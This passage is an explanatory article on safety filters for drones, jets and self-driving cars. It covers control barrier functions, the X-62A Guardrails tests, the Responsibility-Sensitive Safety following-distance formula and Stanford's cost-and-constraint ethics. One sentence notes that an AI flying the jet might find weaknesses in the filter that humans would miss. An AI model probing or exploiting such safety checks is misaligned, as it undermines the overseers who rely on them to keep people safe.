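Here x is the state, such as position and speed, u is the command, and a prime means the rate of change over time. f(x) describes how the system behaves without any command, like a drone coasting forwards, and g(x) describes how strongly the command affects it. The designers then choose a function h that measures the safety margin, with h(x) ≥ 0 inside the safe set and h(x) = 0 on its edge.

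To find how fast the margin changes, one multiplies the rate of change of each part of the state by its effect on h. Writing ∇h for the list of those effects gives

h′ = ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u

The filter permits only commands for which

h′ ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant, the γ of the corridor robot. If the margin always shrank as fast as this allows, it would follow the curve h(0)e^(−αt), which gets closer and closer to zero without reaching it. Any permitted command keeps the margin on or above that curve, so a system that starts in the safe set stays there. Garg, Usevitch and colleagues (2023), in *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*, state the theorem for a wider class of functions in place of αh. For h to count as a control barrier function, the machine must have a permitted command available at every point of the safe set. Writing down a distance is easy, but showing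 that the brakes can always obey it is usually the hard part.

Many commands may satisfy the condition. The filter picks the one nearest to the request:

minimise |u − u_requested|² subject to ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·g(x)u ≥ −αh

The squared distance and the straight-line condition make this a *quadratic program*, which a computer can solve many times a second.

### A drone near a geofence

A *geofence* is a boundary in software that an aircraft must not cross. Suppose a drone flies straight towards one at 10 metres per second, and its operator wants it to stay at least 5 metres away. With d for the distance to the fence, the margin is h = d − 5. The margin shrinks at the drone's speed v, so the condition becomes

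v ≤ α(d − 5)

With α at 0.5 per second, the filter allows a speed of 10 metres per second only while d − 5 is at least 20 metres, so it starts to act 25 metres from the fence. From there it lowers the speed in proportion to the remaining margin, which requires braking at αv, initially 5 metres per second squared. A drone that can brake at only 3 metres per second squared cannot slow down that quickly. With α at 0.3 per second, the filter starts to act about 38 metres from the fence and never requires braking at more than 3 metres per second squared.

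| Drone at 10 m/s that can brake at 3 m/s² | α = 0.5 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the fence when the filter acts | 25 m | 38.3 m |
| Braking that the condition demands | 5 m/s² | 3 m/s² |
| Room left before the 5-metre margin | 20 m | 33.3 m |
| Room the drone needs to stop | 16.7 m | 16.7 m |

With α at 0.5, the drone breaks the condition, so the proof no longer applies. It still stops in time, with about 3 metres to spare, if it brakes as hard as it can. The drone can therefore lose the guarantee without crossing the line, but above 12 metres per second it would do both. At 15 metres per second, it would stop 2.5 metres beyond the fence itself.

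The filter corrects only the unsafe part of a command, whereas an emergency stop would cancel all of it. If the drone is 15 metres from the fence and its operator requests 10 metres per second towards the fence and 6 along it, a filter with α set to 0.3 reduces the speed towards the fence to 3 metres per second and leaves the speed along it at 6.

So far the command has been a speed, but a real drone's motors change its acceleration, so the command does not appear in h′. Garg and colleagues describe a remedy called a *higher-order* barrier function, which treats the slack in the speed condition, α(d − 5) − v, as a second margin and applies the same kind of rule to it. With both constants at 0.3 per second, the drone would begin braking about 72 metres from the fence and never brake harder than about 1.1 metres per second squared. The braking is gentler, but the drone has to slow down over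 a much larger area.

The fence's position and 5-metre margin depend on what is behind it, and an operator or an aviation authority has to decide how far aircraft should stay from an airport or a school playground.

### A pilot tries to break through

In September 2024 the US Air Force Test Pilot School tried out a barrier-function filter on the X-62A VISTA, an F-16 that Lockheed Martin had modified for testing new control software. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe 14 test scenarios over five flights from Edwards Air Force Base in California. To their knowledge, nobody had used control barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft before. Earlier work, such as *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-Wing Aircraft With Control Barrier Functions* by Molnar, Kannan and colleagues, had used them only in simulation.

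The filter, called Guardrails, combines the two approaches. Like Auto GCAS, it predicts a backup manoeuvre, in this case a level turn through 180 degrees. The smallest margin along the predicted path becomes h. Instead of solving an optimisation, Guardrails then mixes the pilot's command with the one for the backup turn:

u = (1 − λ)u_pilot + λu_backup, with λ = e^(−βh)

Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally, but it rises to 1 at the edge of the safe set, where the backup turn has full control. The constant β determines how suddenly λ changes. Mixing the pilot's command with the backup command does not always give the smallest possible correction, but it is quick to compute, even for a model with eight state variables.

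Predicting the backup manoeuvre also accounts for weak brakes. For the drone, the backup would be a full stop at 3 metres per second squared, which takes 16.7 metres from a speed of 10 metres per second. At that speed, the computed safe set would therefore end about 22 metres from the fence, and nobody would need to find a suitable α.

In one test the filter had to keep the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly through the ceiling and then the floor. The jet stayed within both limits, but it bobbed up and down near them as the pilot steered towards the boundary and the filter corrected its path. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced this by taking more control away from the pilot, but they gave priority to the pilot's authority. As with Auto GCAS, the designers had to decide how much a person may do close to danger, because the barrier function did not determine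 this.

In another test, the jet flew straight at a geofence. The filter banked it until it was flying alongside the fence, and for about 25 seconds the pilot tried unsuccessfully to roll towards it. Other tests combined the fence with an altitude floor and a limit of 4 g on the pilot. A level turn needs a g-force of 1 divided by the cosine of the bank angle, so the 75-degree bank that the jet reached in one test needs about 3.9 g. The g-force limit therefore determines how tightly the jet can turn and how far from the fence it has to start turning. A filter that did not account for this interaction could steer the jet into a position where it had to break one of the limits.

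Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate, although the measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. They had limited the g-force that the filter commands, assuming the jet would follow smoothly, but the real controls overshot. This matters little for a 4 g limit in a test flight, but the same overshoot could have been fatal if the limit had been the load at which a wing breaks. The jet also lost speed rapidly in some tests, because the filter did not control airspeed and had no limit that would have prevented this.

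A human flew the X-62A in these tests, but an AI can also fly it. An AI might find weaknesses that a human would not think to look for. Andrew Singletary also heads 3Laws, a company that develops such filters, so tests by an independent group would be stronger evidence.

### Reachability and predictive filters

Wabersich and colleagues compare barrier functions with two other ways of building a filter. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* calculates the largest possible safe set by working backwards from failures and marking every state from which no command can prevent one. This avoids the needless caution of the pendulum's switching filter, but the calculation usually needs a grid covering every combination of the state variables' values. With 100 values per variable, the grid would have 10,000 points for a pendulum with two variables and 10,000 trillion for the X-62A model, which has eight.

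A *predictive safety filter* plans a short path ahead. The path starts with a command as close as possible to the requested one and ends in a small region that engineers already know is safe. The filter carries out the first step and then plans again. If it finds no new plan, it can follow the rest of the previous one. Stanford researchers have used a similar optimisation over a planned path to express ethical principles in test cars.

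Planning ahead also helps with a weakness of barrier functions. Garg and colleagues call them myopic because they pick the best command for the present instant only. A drone heading for a corner between two fences may satisfy the barrier condition at every moment and still get stuck there, when a small turn earlier would have taken it past. But planning takes more computation, which the filter has to finish before the next command is due.

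### What the proofs assume

All three methods rely on a model of the system. The one behind Guardrails treats the jet as a point with no wind acting on it and with its nose pointing exactly where it is going. Singletary and colleagues defend this simplification by citing drones and legged robots that have stayed safe with even cruder models. Those examples are reasonable evidence that a crude model can work, but they do not establish how large the error is for a particular aircraft. The overshoots in g-force directly measure that error. To address them, the researchers suggest a stricter limit on the command or a more detailed model of the controls.

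The proofs also depend on accurate measurements of the aircraft's state. Wabersich and colleagues assume continuous, direct measurements, which no real aircraft has. Garg and colleagues allow for errors with a known upper bound. If the drone's position may be wrong by up to 3 metres, the filter subtracts 3 metres from the margin and, with α at 0.3, acts from about 41 metres instead of 38. A similar correction covers gusts up to a known strength. If someone jams or fakes the satellite signal and the error grows to 100 metres, the filter will enforce the limit in the wrong place. Auto GCAS switches itself off when its sensor data appear unreliable, but a drone that did the same would fly on without a fence, so its designers would need another fallback, such as landing.

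The theory also assumes that the filter corrects the command continuously, but a digital controller holds each command until the next update. At ten updates a second, the drone travels a metre between corrections. Garg and colleagues include methods that account for this gap, though these methods require a larger margin.

The newest work makes some of these assumptions easier to meet. Guardrails accounts for the limits of the controls by predicting the backup manoeuvre, whereas with a classic barrier function the engineer must check separately that the brakes can slow the vehicle in time. It also accepts margins whose slope changes abruptly, such as the distance to the nearer of two fences. But its proof still requires an accurate model and an accurate position. When a neural network supplies the safe set, as in Derajić's work on robot navigation from the same year, any guarantee also depends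 on how well the network has learned that set.

Engineers can also correct the model with data from the machine itself, as the second half of the article by Wabersich and colleagues describes. Some of these methods give guarantees that hold only with a certain probability. If a guarantee held with 99.9% probability on each flight, and flights were independent, there would be a 63% chance that it failed to hold on at least one of 1,000 flights.

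## A formula for safe distance between cars

A safety filter for road traffic needs assumptions about what other drivers will do, because the car ahead, unlike the ground or a geofence, moves and may brake at any moment. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed such assumptions, and rules based on them, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They called the model *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes cameras and software for driver assistance and self-driving cars.

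They started from tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which imposes a *duty of care*: people whose actions could harm others must take reasonable care. Courts decide what was reasonable case by case, after the crash. A computer that has to choose how hard to brake needs the answer in advance and in numbers. RSS breaks the duty down into five rules:

1. Stay far enough behind the car ahead to avoid running into it.
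2. When changing lanes, do not squeeze in dangerously close to another car.
3. Treat right of way as something other drivers give you, and brake if they don't.
4. Be careful where you cannot see.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another one, you must.

A car that follows these rules can still crash. In the middle lane of a crowded motorway, it cannot escape a neighbouring driver who is determined to ram it. According to Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a car could rule out such situations only by staying in the parking lot. RSS aims to ensure that the car never *causes* a crash. Courts normally assign blame after a crash, but RSS makes avoiding blame a condition that the controller has to meet while driving.

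### How much room to leave

The best-known formula in RSS comes from the first rule. Two cars drive in the same direction, the rear one at speed v and the front one at speed w. The front car suddenly brakes at B, the hardest braking that the rear car has to allow for. The rear car needs a response time ρ before its brakes act, and in the worst case it accelerates at a rate a during that time. Then it brakes at b or more.

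During the response time, the rear car covers vρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v + aρ. Stopping from that speed takes another (v + aρ)²/(2b), by the same rule that gave the corridor robot its 2 metres. The front car also rolls forward while it stops, by w²/(2B), and the rear car can use that space. The gap has to cover the difference:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

or zero if this comes out negative.

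If two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, and a, b and B are 3, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the rear car travels 15.4 metres before its brakes act and 124.0 metres while braking. The front car travels 56.3 metres while braking, so the required gap is about 83 metres.

The formula compares only where the two cars stop. That is enough when the front car brakes harder than the rear one, because the gap is then smallest either at the start or at the end. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, a study funded by Mobileye's parent company Intel, that the formula can fail when the rear car has the better brakes. If the front vehicle is an old van that brakes at 4 m/s² and the car behind it brakes at 8 m/s², the formula gives a gap of zero. The car would then hit the van while both are still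 moving, even though the formula has it stopping 35 metres behind. Their proposed correction gives a gap of 2.4 metres. Hardly anyone follows that closely at 108 km/h, so the error matters little in practice, but the original proof depended on a condition that real traffic can violate.

### Choosing the numbers

If the designers assume the rear car brakes at 6 metres per second squared instead of 4, the required gap falls from 83 metres to 42. The last column of the table is for cars 5 metres long that all keep exactly the required gap.

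| Assumed braking (m/s²) | Required gap | Gap in seconds | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rear 4, front 8 | 83 m | 2.8 | 1,200 |
| Rear 6, front 8 | 42 m | 1.4 | 2,300 |
| Rear 6, front 10 | 53 m | 1.8 | 1,900 |
| Rear 6, front unlimited | 98 m | 3.3 | 1,000 |

A modern car can brake at 6 m/s² on a dry road. If it follows at 42 metres and a wet patch limits its braking to 4 m/s², then in the worst case it hits the stopped car in front at about 18 metres per second, or 65 km/h. Mechanics gives the crash speed and the number of cars a lane can carry, but somebody has to decide how rare such patches must be before a car may ignore them, and whether the remaining risk is worth a lane that carries almost twice as many cars. The choice of b also affects who bears the risk, since a car that plans to brake at 6 m/s² is rougher on its passengers and gives the driver behind less time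 to react.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the parameters as a trade-off between soundness and usefulness, and argue that regulation should set them. Weast (2020), then at Intel, calls the result a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness" in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*.

Some researchers have taken the formula's values directly from driving custom. German drivers learn to leave half the speedometer reading in metres, so 50 metres at 100 km/h. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) sets the braking value b to 6 so that the RSS distance roughly matches this driving-school rule (with its other values, the formula gives 48 metres). *SafeCast* (2025) infers the braking and acceleration limits from recordings of traffic. This suits its purpose of predicting what drivers will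 do, but it would be dubious as a standard of care. If the recorded drivers tailgate, tailgating becomes reasonable under that standard, and a court need not accept common practice as an excuse.

### The proper response and who is to blame

RSS defines a gap smaller than d as dangerous and prescribes a *proper response*. During its response time, the rear car may accelerate at no more than a. It must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The front car must not brake harder than B.

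*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, describes each rule as a condition paired with a response. The car can check the condition from present speeds and positions, and the response is safe to start whenever the condition holds. In the terms used in earlier sections, the condition defines a safe set and the response is the fallback. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) builds RSS into a Simplex design in this way, with the proper response as the simple controller.

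Cars must also keep a safe sideways distance. A situation counts as dangerous only when the lengthwise and sideways distances are both too short, and the required response depends on which became too short last. Suppose a car 10 metres ahead in the next lane starts to move over. The lengthwise distance was already too short, but this was harmless while the cars were in separate lanes. The sideways distance becomes too short last, so the car ahead must stop moving over. If it continues and the other car hits it from behind, the car that cut in is responsible, even though the driver behind is usually presumed to be at fault.

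The general rule in RSS is that whoever failed to respond properly once the situation became dangerous is responsible for the crash.

The proof that nobody crashes if everybody complies also starts from the moment a situation becomes dangerous, which must come before any collision. At that moment, the gap between two cars is by definition still just large enough for the proper response to work. The cars continue the response until the danger has passed or they have stopped moving towards each other, and the same argument applies to the next dangerous situation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the proof to junctions, pedestrians and hidden vehicles, and call the result "Utopia is possible". *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the lengthwise part with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof.

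For the proof to work, the duties must never conflict. A car calculates its response to each of the other cars separately and then obeys the strictest limit. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did not include a duty to speed up for a car approaching fast from behind in the basic rules, because a car might then have to speed up and also brake for a car ahead. This is sensible, but it means that they drew the line between care and negligence partly according to what a computer could check.

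Under RSS, a crash can also be nobody's fault. Suppose a car follows another at a safe distance, and the leading car swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle, which the follower then hits. With the numbers that gave a 42-metre gap, the follower may need 98 metres to stop. RSS allows the follower to assume that the car ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of it, so the follower is not responsible. The car that swerved behaved improperly, but it was not part of the collision, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether it can be blamed. They rejected requiring every car to leave its full stopping distance because ordinary motorway traffic does not drive that way.

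### Drivers who break the rules

The fifth rule deals with some drivers who don't comply. If another driver fails to respond properly, the self-driving car predicts that he will keep going as he is and looks for a way to avoid him by braking or swerving. The manoeuvre must not breach the car's basic duties to anyone else.

That condition ranks not causing a crash above preventing one, much as the requirements for Auto GCAS put "do no harm" first. If a child ran into the road too close for the car to stop, but the car could swerve and scrape an empty parked van, most people would want it to scrape the van. RSS does not require this, because the scrape would be another crash, and it would hold the car responsible for the damage. The rule is thus a moral constraint in the strict sense, and here it looks wrong. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous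 Spatial Interactions* (2025) criticizes RSS more generally for assigning responsibility badly when a vehicle departs from the proper response and somebody benefits. To permit the swerve, a designer would have to weigh one harm against another, as Stanford's engineers did when they ranked road users for their test cars.

What a car must do near a pedestrian depends on who has priority. On a residential street, the car must be able to stop at least half a metre from somebody standing in the road. At a crossing where the pedestrian has a red light, the car may drive at normal speed. It must stop if the pedestrian steps out while it still can, but if he steps out too late for that and the car hits him, the car is not responsible under the formula. Many drivers would slow down anyway on seeing a distracted teenager at the kerb, and a driver who didn't might well lose in court.

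A car could therefore satisfy RSS perfectly and still be in many crashes, which matters to its passengers whoever is at fault. The Mobileye researchers also propose fitting RSS to cars driven by people. In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018) point out that ordinary emergency braking acts only when a collision is close at current speeds, usually two seconds away or less. A car doing 10 metres per second just 3 centimetres behind one doing 9.99 has three seconds left, so the system does nothing. An RSS version would brake gently as soon as the gap became too short. They estimate that this would prevent about 99% of front-to-rear crashes, whereas existing systems are associated with a 64% reduction in front-to-rear crashes that cause injuries. The 99% figure does not come from a trial and assumes that the technology fails in fewer than one in a hundred dangerous situations.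 Drivers could also switch the system off.

### When the car fails to see

All the proofs assume that the car knows the positions and speeds of other road users. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (2020) notes that RSS assumes perfect detection and no malfunctions, and adds separate monitoring to compensate. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) observes that even the first rule is not guaranteed if the car does not detect the vehicle in front.

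Weast replies that many sensing errors are harmless. A car that misses an object 50 metres off the road would have acted the same way if it had seen it, and extra distance can make up for small errors in position. Redundancy addresses the dangerous errors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at most one serious sensing mistake in a billion hours. Proving this by driving would take a billion hours, or about 30 billion miles, and any change to the software would mean starting again. They instead propose three sensing systems based on different technologies, which decide by majority whether a situation is dangerous. If each system misses a real danger with probability p per hour, raises a false alarm equally often, and errs independently of the others, the combined probability of a mistake is at most 6p². Each system can then fail about once in 77,000 hours and still meet the target, and engineers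 can test for that rate with recorded drives.

The argument depends on the sensor systems failing independently. In Weast's version, a camera system and a radar-and-lidar system each fail once in 10,000 hours, and both fail together once in 100 million. If one in a hundred camera failures coincided with a failure of the other system, say in heavy spray at night, they would fail together once in a million hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the same bad weather causes different mistakes, with cameras missing objects and lidar detecting objects that aren't there. They also allow for some dependence by multiplying the bound by a constant. But someone has to measure that constant, and testing each system separately doesn't show how often they fail together, so it is hard to avoid the enormous test drive that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rejected for driving decisions.

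### The price of caution

Koopman and colleagues calculated the required gap at 25 metres per second for different brakes and road surfaces. It ranged from 1.4 metres, for a car with excellent brakes behind one with very poor brakes, to 727 metres, for a car on ice behind one that can stop almost at once. A fixed gap long enough for every case would be too long to be useful on a dry summer day. The car also cannot determine which case applies, because tyres wear, brakes fade, and the vehicle ahead may be on clear road while the one behind is on ice.

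Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing driving conditions into many small categories, such as dry and flat, or freezing with possible ice on bridges, and proving the distance safe within each. The car then estimates which category applies. On a street lined with parked cars, it would drive normally at midnight, more slowly when children are about, and very slowly after a ball rolls into the road. The proof still holds within each category, but the uncertainty is now in whether the car has chosen the right one, as they acknowledge.

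Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues answer the charge of excessive caution by capping B, the hardest braking a car must allow for in the vehicle ahead. Without a cap, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were already stationary, as in the last row of the table above. Weast makes the same point about race cars, arguing that a self-driving car that allowed for their brakes would leave huge gaps and annoy everyone. The 2018 paper also lets braking build up gradually, which is smoother but takes more room. If a car at 30 metres per second needs a second to build up to 4 metres per second squared, its stopping distance grows by about 15 metres.

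Simulations suggest that RSS can still be too cautious. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compared several safety designs in cars with faults added to their software. The RSS design could not keep the car going in any test where an object stayed in front of it, and its interventions required braking at 8 metres per second squared, close to an emergency stop. Developers of a rival design ran the comparison and tested only one way of using RSS, so it does not show how a well-tuned version would perform on the road.

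### Current use and IEEE 2846

Mobileye uses RSS. In June 2026, its *MaaS and Robotaxis at Scale* named RSS as one of two safety frameworks for the company's robotaxi system. In the other, an independent "guardian" checks the main system's decisions. According to Mobileye's *AV Safety*, the German testing company TÜV SÜD certified Mobileye's safety approach in May 2026 for Level 4, meaning cars that drive themselves under set conditions with no human ready to take over. Mobileye has also announced that it will run its own robotaxi service, and that service's crash record would be better evidence of safety than a certificate.

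Researchers elsewhere mostly use RSS as a measuring tool. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies it to cars that send some of their driving computation to outside computers and may have to switch back. In the 83-metre example, each extra tenth of a second of response time adds about 5.5 metres to the safe distance. *ScenePilot* (2026) uses RSS to generate test scenes, but calls RSS distances intentionally conservative and replaces them with ones closer to the physical limit. It looks for situations in which a crash is physically avoidable but the car's software fails to avoid it.

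The wider industry has standardised the assumptions without adopting the formula. In 2022 the engineers' association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard that defines what it calls a "minimum set of reasonable assumptions" about other road users for developers of safety models to consider. A developer must allow for the car in front braking, for example, but the standard does not specify how hard that car might brake. A companion guide from April 2025, IEEE 3321, sets out steps for applying the assumptions, and an amendment from May 2026 covers more scenarios and kinds of road user.

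According to IEEE (2026), the group responsible for these documents has eight voting members: Aurora, Denso, Foretellix, Nvidia, Qualcomm, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. Intel and Mobileye are not among them. Regulators such as the US Department of Transportation occasionally attend as observers, although the inventors of RSS had wanted regulation to determine what drivers may assume about each other.

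## Stanford's test cars: ethical principles as costs and constraints

Unlike RSS, a method from Stanford University would let a self-driving car scrape an empty parked van to avoid a child, because it ranks collisions by who or what the car hits. *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles* (Gerdes and Thornton, 2016) describes how to write such a ranking into the software that steers and brakes the car.

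### Planning two seconds and using a tenth

The Stanford cars use *model predictive control*, which repeats four steps:

1. Measure the car's position and speed, and predict where different sequences of steering and braking commands would take it over the next few seconds.
2. Find the sequence with the lowest cost among those that satisfy the constraints.
3. Carry out only the first command.
4. Measure again and start over.

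A controller that plans two seconds ahead in steps of a tenth of a second computes twenty commands but carries out only the first. It uses the other nineteen to check that the first leads to a sensible outcome. Replanning at each step provides feedback, because the new plan can correct for a gust of wind or a pedestrian who has changed direction. The predictive safety filter for aircraft works similarly, but it only corrects another controller's commands, whereas the optimisation in Stanford's cars generates the driving commands itself.

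### Costs and constraints

To keep a car on a path without jerky steering, Gerdes and Thornton use this cost:

J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

The first sum adds the squares of e, the car's distance from the path at a series of future points. The second adds the changes in the steering angle δ from one step to the next. The designer picks the weights C₁ and C₂.

Suppose the car is half a metre off its path. A sharp correction leaves errors of 0.5, 0.1, 0 and 0 metres at the next four points and requires steering changes totalling 8 degrees. A gentle one leaves errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 metres and requires 2 degrees. With C₁ at 10 and C₂ at 0.1, the sharp correction has a cost of 3.4 and the gentle one 5.6, so the car turns sharply. Raising C₂ to 1 changes the costs to 10.6 and 7.4, so the car turns gently.

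A controller of this kind evaluates every command by its predicted results, so Gerdes and Thornton compare its cost function to consequentialism. They compare a hard constraint to a deontological rule because the optimiser rejects any plan that breaks it, however smooth or quick the plan is.

Gerdes and Thornton advise against replacing constraints with very large costs, such as making a collision with a pedestrian a million times as costly as a turn of the wheel. Costs of such different sizes can make the optimisation numerically unstable, so that the commands change abruptly or become extreme. Adding the costs into a single sum also implies that a pedestrian's safety can be traded for smoother steering, which nobody wants to do at any ratio.

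### Three rules, ranked by who is hit

Gerdes and Thornton adapted their rules from the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics:

1. The car should not collide with a pedestrian or cyclist.
2. It should not collide with another vehicle, unless avoiding this would break the first rule.
3. It should not collide with any other object, unless avoiding this would break the first or second rule.

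Asimov's first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The Stanford version replaces harm with collisions, which sensors can detect and a planner can predict. The car only has to sort objects into broad categories, not estimate injuries. Gerdes and Thornton accept that this will sometimes give a worse result, for instance when the car destroys expensive property to save a pedestrian from a bruise. They expect society to tolerate such cases for the sake of a clear priority on human life.

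The rules can conflict, and then the optimisation problem has no solution. Engineers handle this by adding a *slack variable*, s, which measures how far the car breaks a rule. "Stay at least 1 metre from the pedestrian" becomes "stay at least 1 − s metres away", where s cannot be negative, and the cost function adds a large penalty for each metre of s. If the car can obey the rule, a large enough penalty keeps s at zero. Otherwise, the optimiser searches for the violation with the lowest total cost.

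Suppose the car has to pass between a pedestrian and a parked van, and the gap is half a metre too narrow to leave a metre on each side. With penalties of 1,000 per metre for the pedestrian and 100 for the van, taking the half metre from the pedestrian's side adds a penalty of 500, while taking it from the van's side adds 50. The car therefore leaves the pedestrian the full metre. The corridor robot's squared penalty would split the shortfall between the two sides.

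The penalties produce the intended ranking only if they are far enough apart. In another situation, the choice might be between passing 10 centimetres too close to the pedestrian, with a penalty of 100, and cutting 1.5 metres into the van's space and hitting it, with a penalty of 150. The car would then pass too close to the pedestrian, although the pedestrian ranks higher. Raising the pedestrian's penalty fixes this case but brings back the numerical trouble that led Gerdes and Thornton to use constraints. *Lexicographic* optimisation avoids this by minimising violations of the first rule before violations of the second, but it requires solving several optimisation problems in a row.

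### A blocked lane

Most conflicts between rules are less dramatic. In Gerdes and Thornton's main example, a car on a two-lane road finds its lane blocked. It can stop, or it can drive round the obstacle on the shoulder or in the oncoming lane. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose stopping has a cost of 100 and using the shoulder a cost of 30. Using the oncoming lane has a cost of 20 in a passing zone, where the law allows overtaking, and 500 where something blocks the view ahead. A hard constraint forbids collisions in every case.

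| Situation | Stop | Shoulder | Oncoming lane | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing zone, nobody coming | 100 | 30 | 20 | Oncoming lane |
| Passing zone, lorry coming | 100 | 30 | Forbidden | Shoulder |
| View blocked | 100 | 30 | 500 | Shoulder |
| View blocked, cyclist on shoulder | 100 | Forbidden | 500 | Stop |
| Both lane boundaries are hard constraints | 100 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Stop |

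In the last row, the car is stuck. It replans every tenth of a second but gets the same answer for as long as the obstacle stays there, even if the designers raise the cost of stopping to a million. As Gerdes and Thornton point out, the stopped car also lengthens the obstacle for drivers behind it.

The cost of 500 accounts for hazards the sensors can't detect. The constraint against collisions rules out the oncoming lane when the sensors detect a lorry, but not when the lorry is hidden behind a bend. A large enough cost elsewhere can still outweigh the 500. If the designers let the cost of stopping grow by 100 for every minute of waiting, the car in the fourth row would pull out without a clear view after about four minutes. To rule this out, the designers would have to make the boundary a hard constraint wherever the view is blocked.

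### What Stanford simulated and drove

The blocked-lane results in the 2016 chapter come from simulations, though engineers had already run the same kind of algorithm on test vehicles. *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (Thornton, 2018) reports experiments with a real car on an obstructed two-lane road with a double yellow line, which drivers may not normally cross. They compared ways of building path tracking, obstacle avoidance and traffic law into a predictive steering controller.

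Thornton also tested a speed controller for a pedestrian crossing in real time on a closed course. Because a car cannot observe whether somebody at the kerb means to cross, the controller continuously estimates the probability that they will and chooses its acceleration accordingly. These experiments show that a car can compute such trade-offs fast enough to use them while driving, but because they took place on a closed course, they do not show how other drivers would respond to a car that leaves its lane.

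To help set the weights, Thornton turned to *virtue ethics*, the view that right action is what a person of good character would do. The 2016 chapter suggests that an automated taxi could put more weight on comfort, as a good chauffeur would, and that an automated ambulance could leave wider margins around pedestrians, in keeping with a doctor's duty to do no harm. Virtue ethics gives engineers a reason to raise or lower a weight, but not a specific value for it.

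### Traffic law as a cost or a constraint

In 2016 Gerdes and Thornton proposed treating collision avoidance as a hard constraint and most traffic laws as costs. This is roughly how people drive, since they slightly exceed the speed limit and cross a double yellow line to get round a double-parked van. Google's early self-driving cars had trouble at four-way stops because they waited for other drivers to stop completely. Google later programmed its cars to exceed the speed limit where that was safer.

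Six years later, Gerdes co-wrote a paper that takes nearly the opposite view. In *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022) argue that a car must obey every explicit traffic rule unless a collision is imminent. They found no clear legal defence for breaking an unambiguous rule just to keep moving. They also argue that cars that follow the rules give lawmakers more control, since a new speed limit would change how every such car drives.

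Where the law uses words like "practicable", the car may interpret them in favour of mobility if the risk is reasonable. For example, some codes let drivers cross the centre line to avoid an obstruction, and a car could treat a double-parked van as one. Where the code has no such exception, the car has to wait, as in the last row of the table. D'Amato and colleagues admit that this may reduce mobility, and want developers to raise the matter with regulators instead of deciding for themselves which laws to follow. That seems the better arrangement, even if some cars get stuck behind vans, because voters can remove legislators, but not programmers, over a bad rule.

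### Avoiding one crash without causing another

D'Amato and colleagues let the car break traffic law when a collision is imminent, modelling this exception on the *necessity defence*. In Florida, for instance, a defendant has to show that the danger was real and imminent, that there was no reasonable alternative, and that the harm avoided outweighed the harm caused. In a California case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, the judge wrote that nobody has to bleed to death in order to obey the Vehicle Code.

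The planner draws three boundaries around the car. Other road users beyond the outermost boundary do not disturb the ride. The middle boundary marks the smallest distance that satisfies the car's duty of care, which depends on speed, road surface and who is nearby. The innermost boundary marks a collision, with a small buffer for sensor error. A predicted breach of this innermost boundary permits the car to break traffic law.

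Suppose a pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 metres per second, on a road with a double yellow line. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car would still hit the pedestrian at nearly 6 metres per second. If the other lane is empty, the car may cross the line, provided that its plan ends with the car obeying traffic law again or safely stopped. Without that condition, a planner that looks ten seconds ahead could avoid one crash with a manoeuvre that causes another in the eleventh second. If there is oncoming traffic, the car must stay in its lane and brake as hard as it can.

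This reverses part of the 2016 ranking. Read literally, the earlier rules would send the car into an oncoming family's vehicle to spare one pedestrian, because pedestrians rank above vehicles. The later principles forbid the car to breach its duty to one road user to help another, and they treat every collision as harm, however minor. They protect the family, who had no part in the original danger. But they also appear to forbid scraping the empty van, for the same reason RSS does, and in that case the 2016 ranking gives the better answer.

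Hölzer (2025), an engineering ethicist in Hamburg, reaches a similar default from the technical side, arguing in *Enter Technico* that cars should brake rather than swerve in crash scenarios. Braking in lane is also easier for other road users to predict.

### Overriding a car that foresees a crash

All the self-driving cars Gerdes and Thornton knew of had a "big red button" that returned control to the driver. The button conflicts with Asimov's ordering, in which protecting human life comes before obeying orders. Gerdes and Thornton ask whether a car should hand over control when it predicts a crash.

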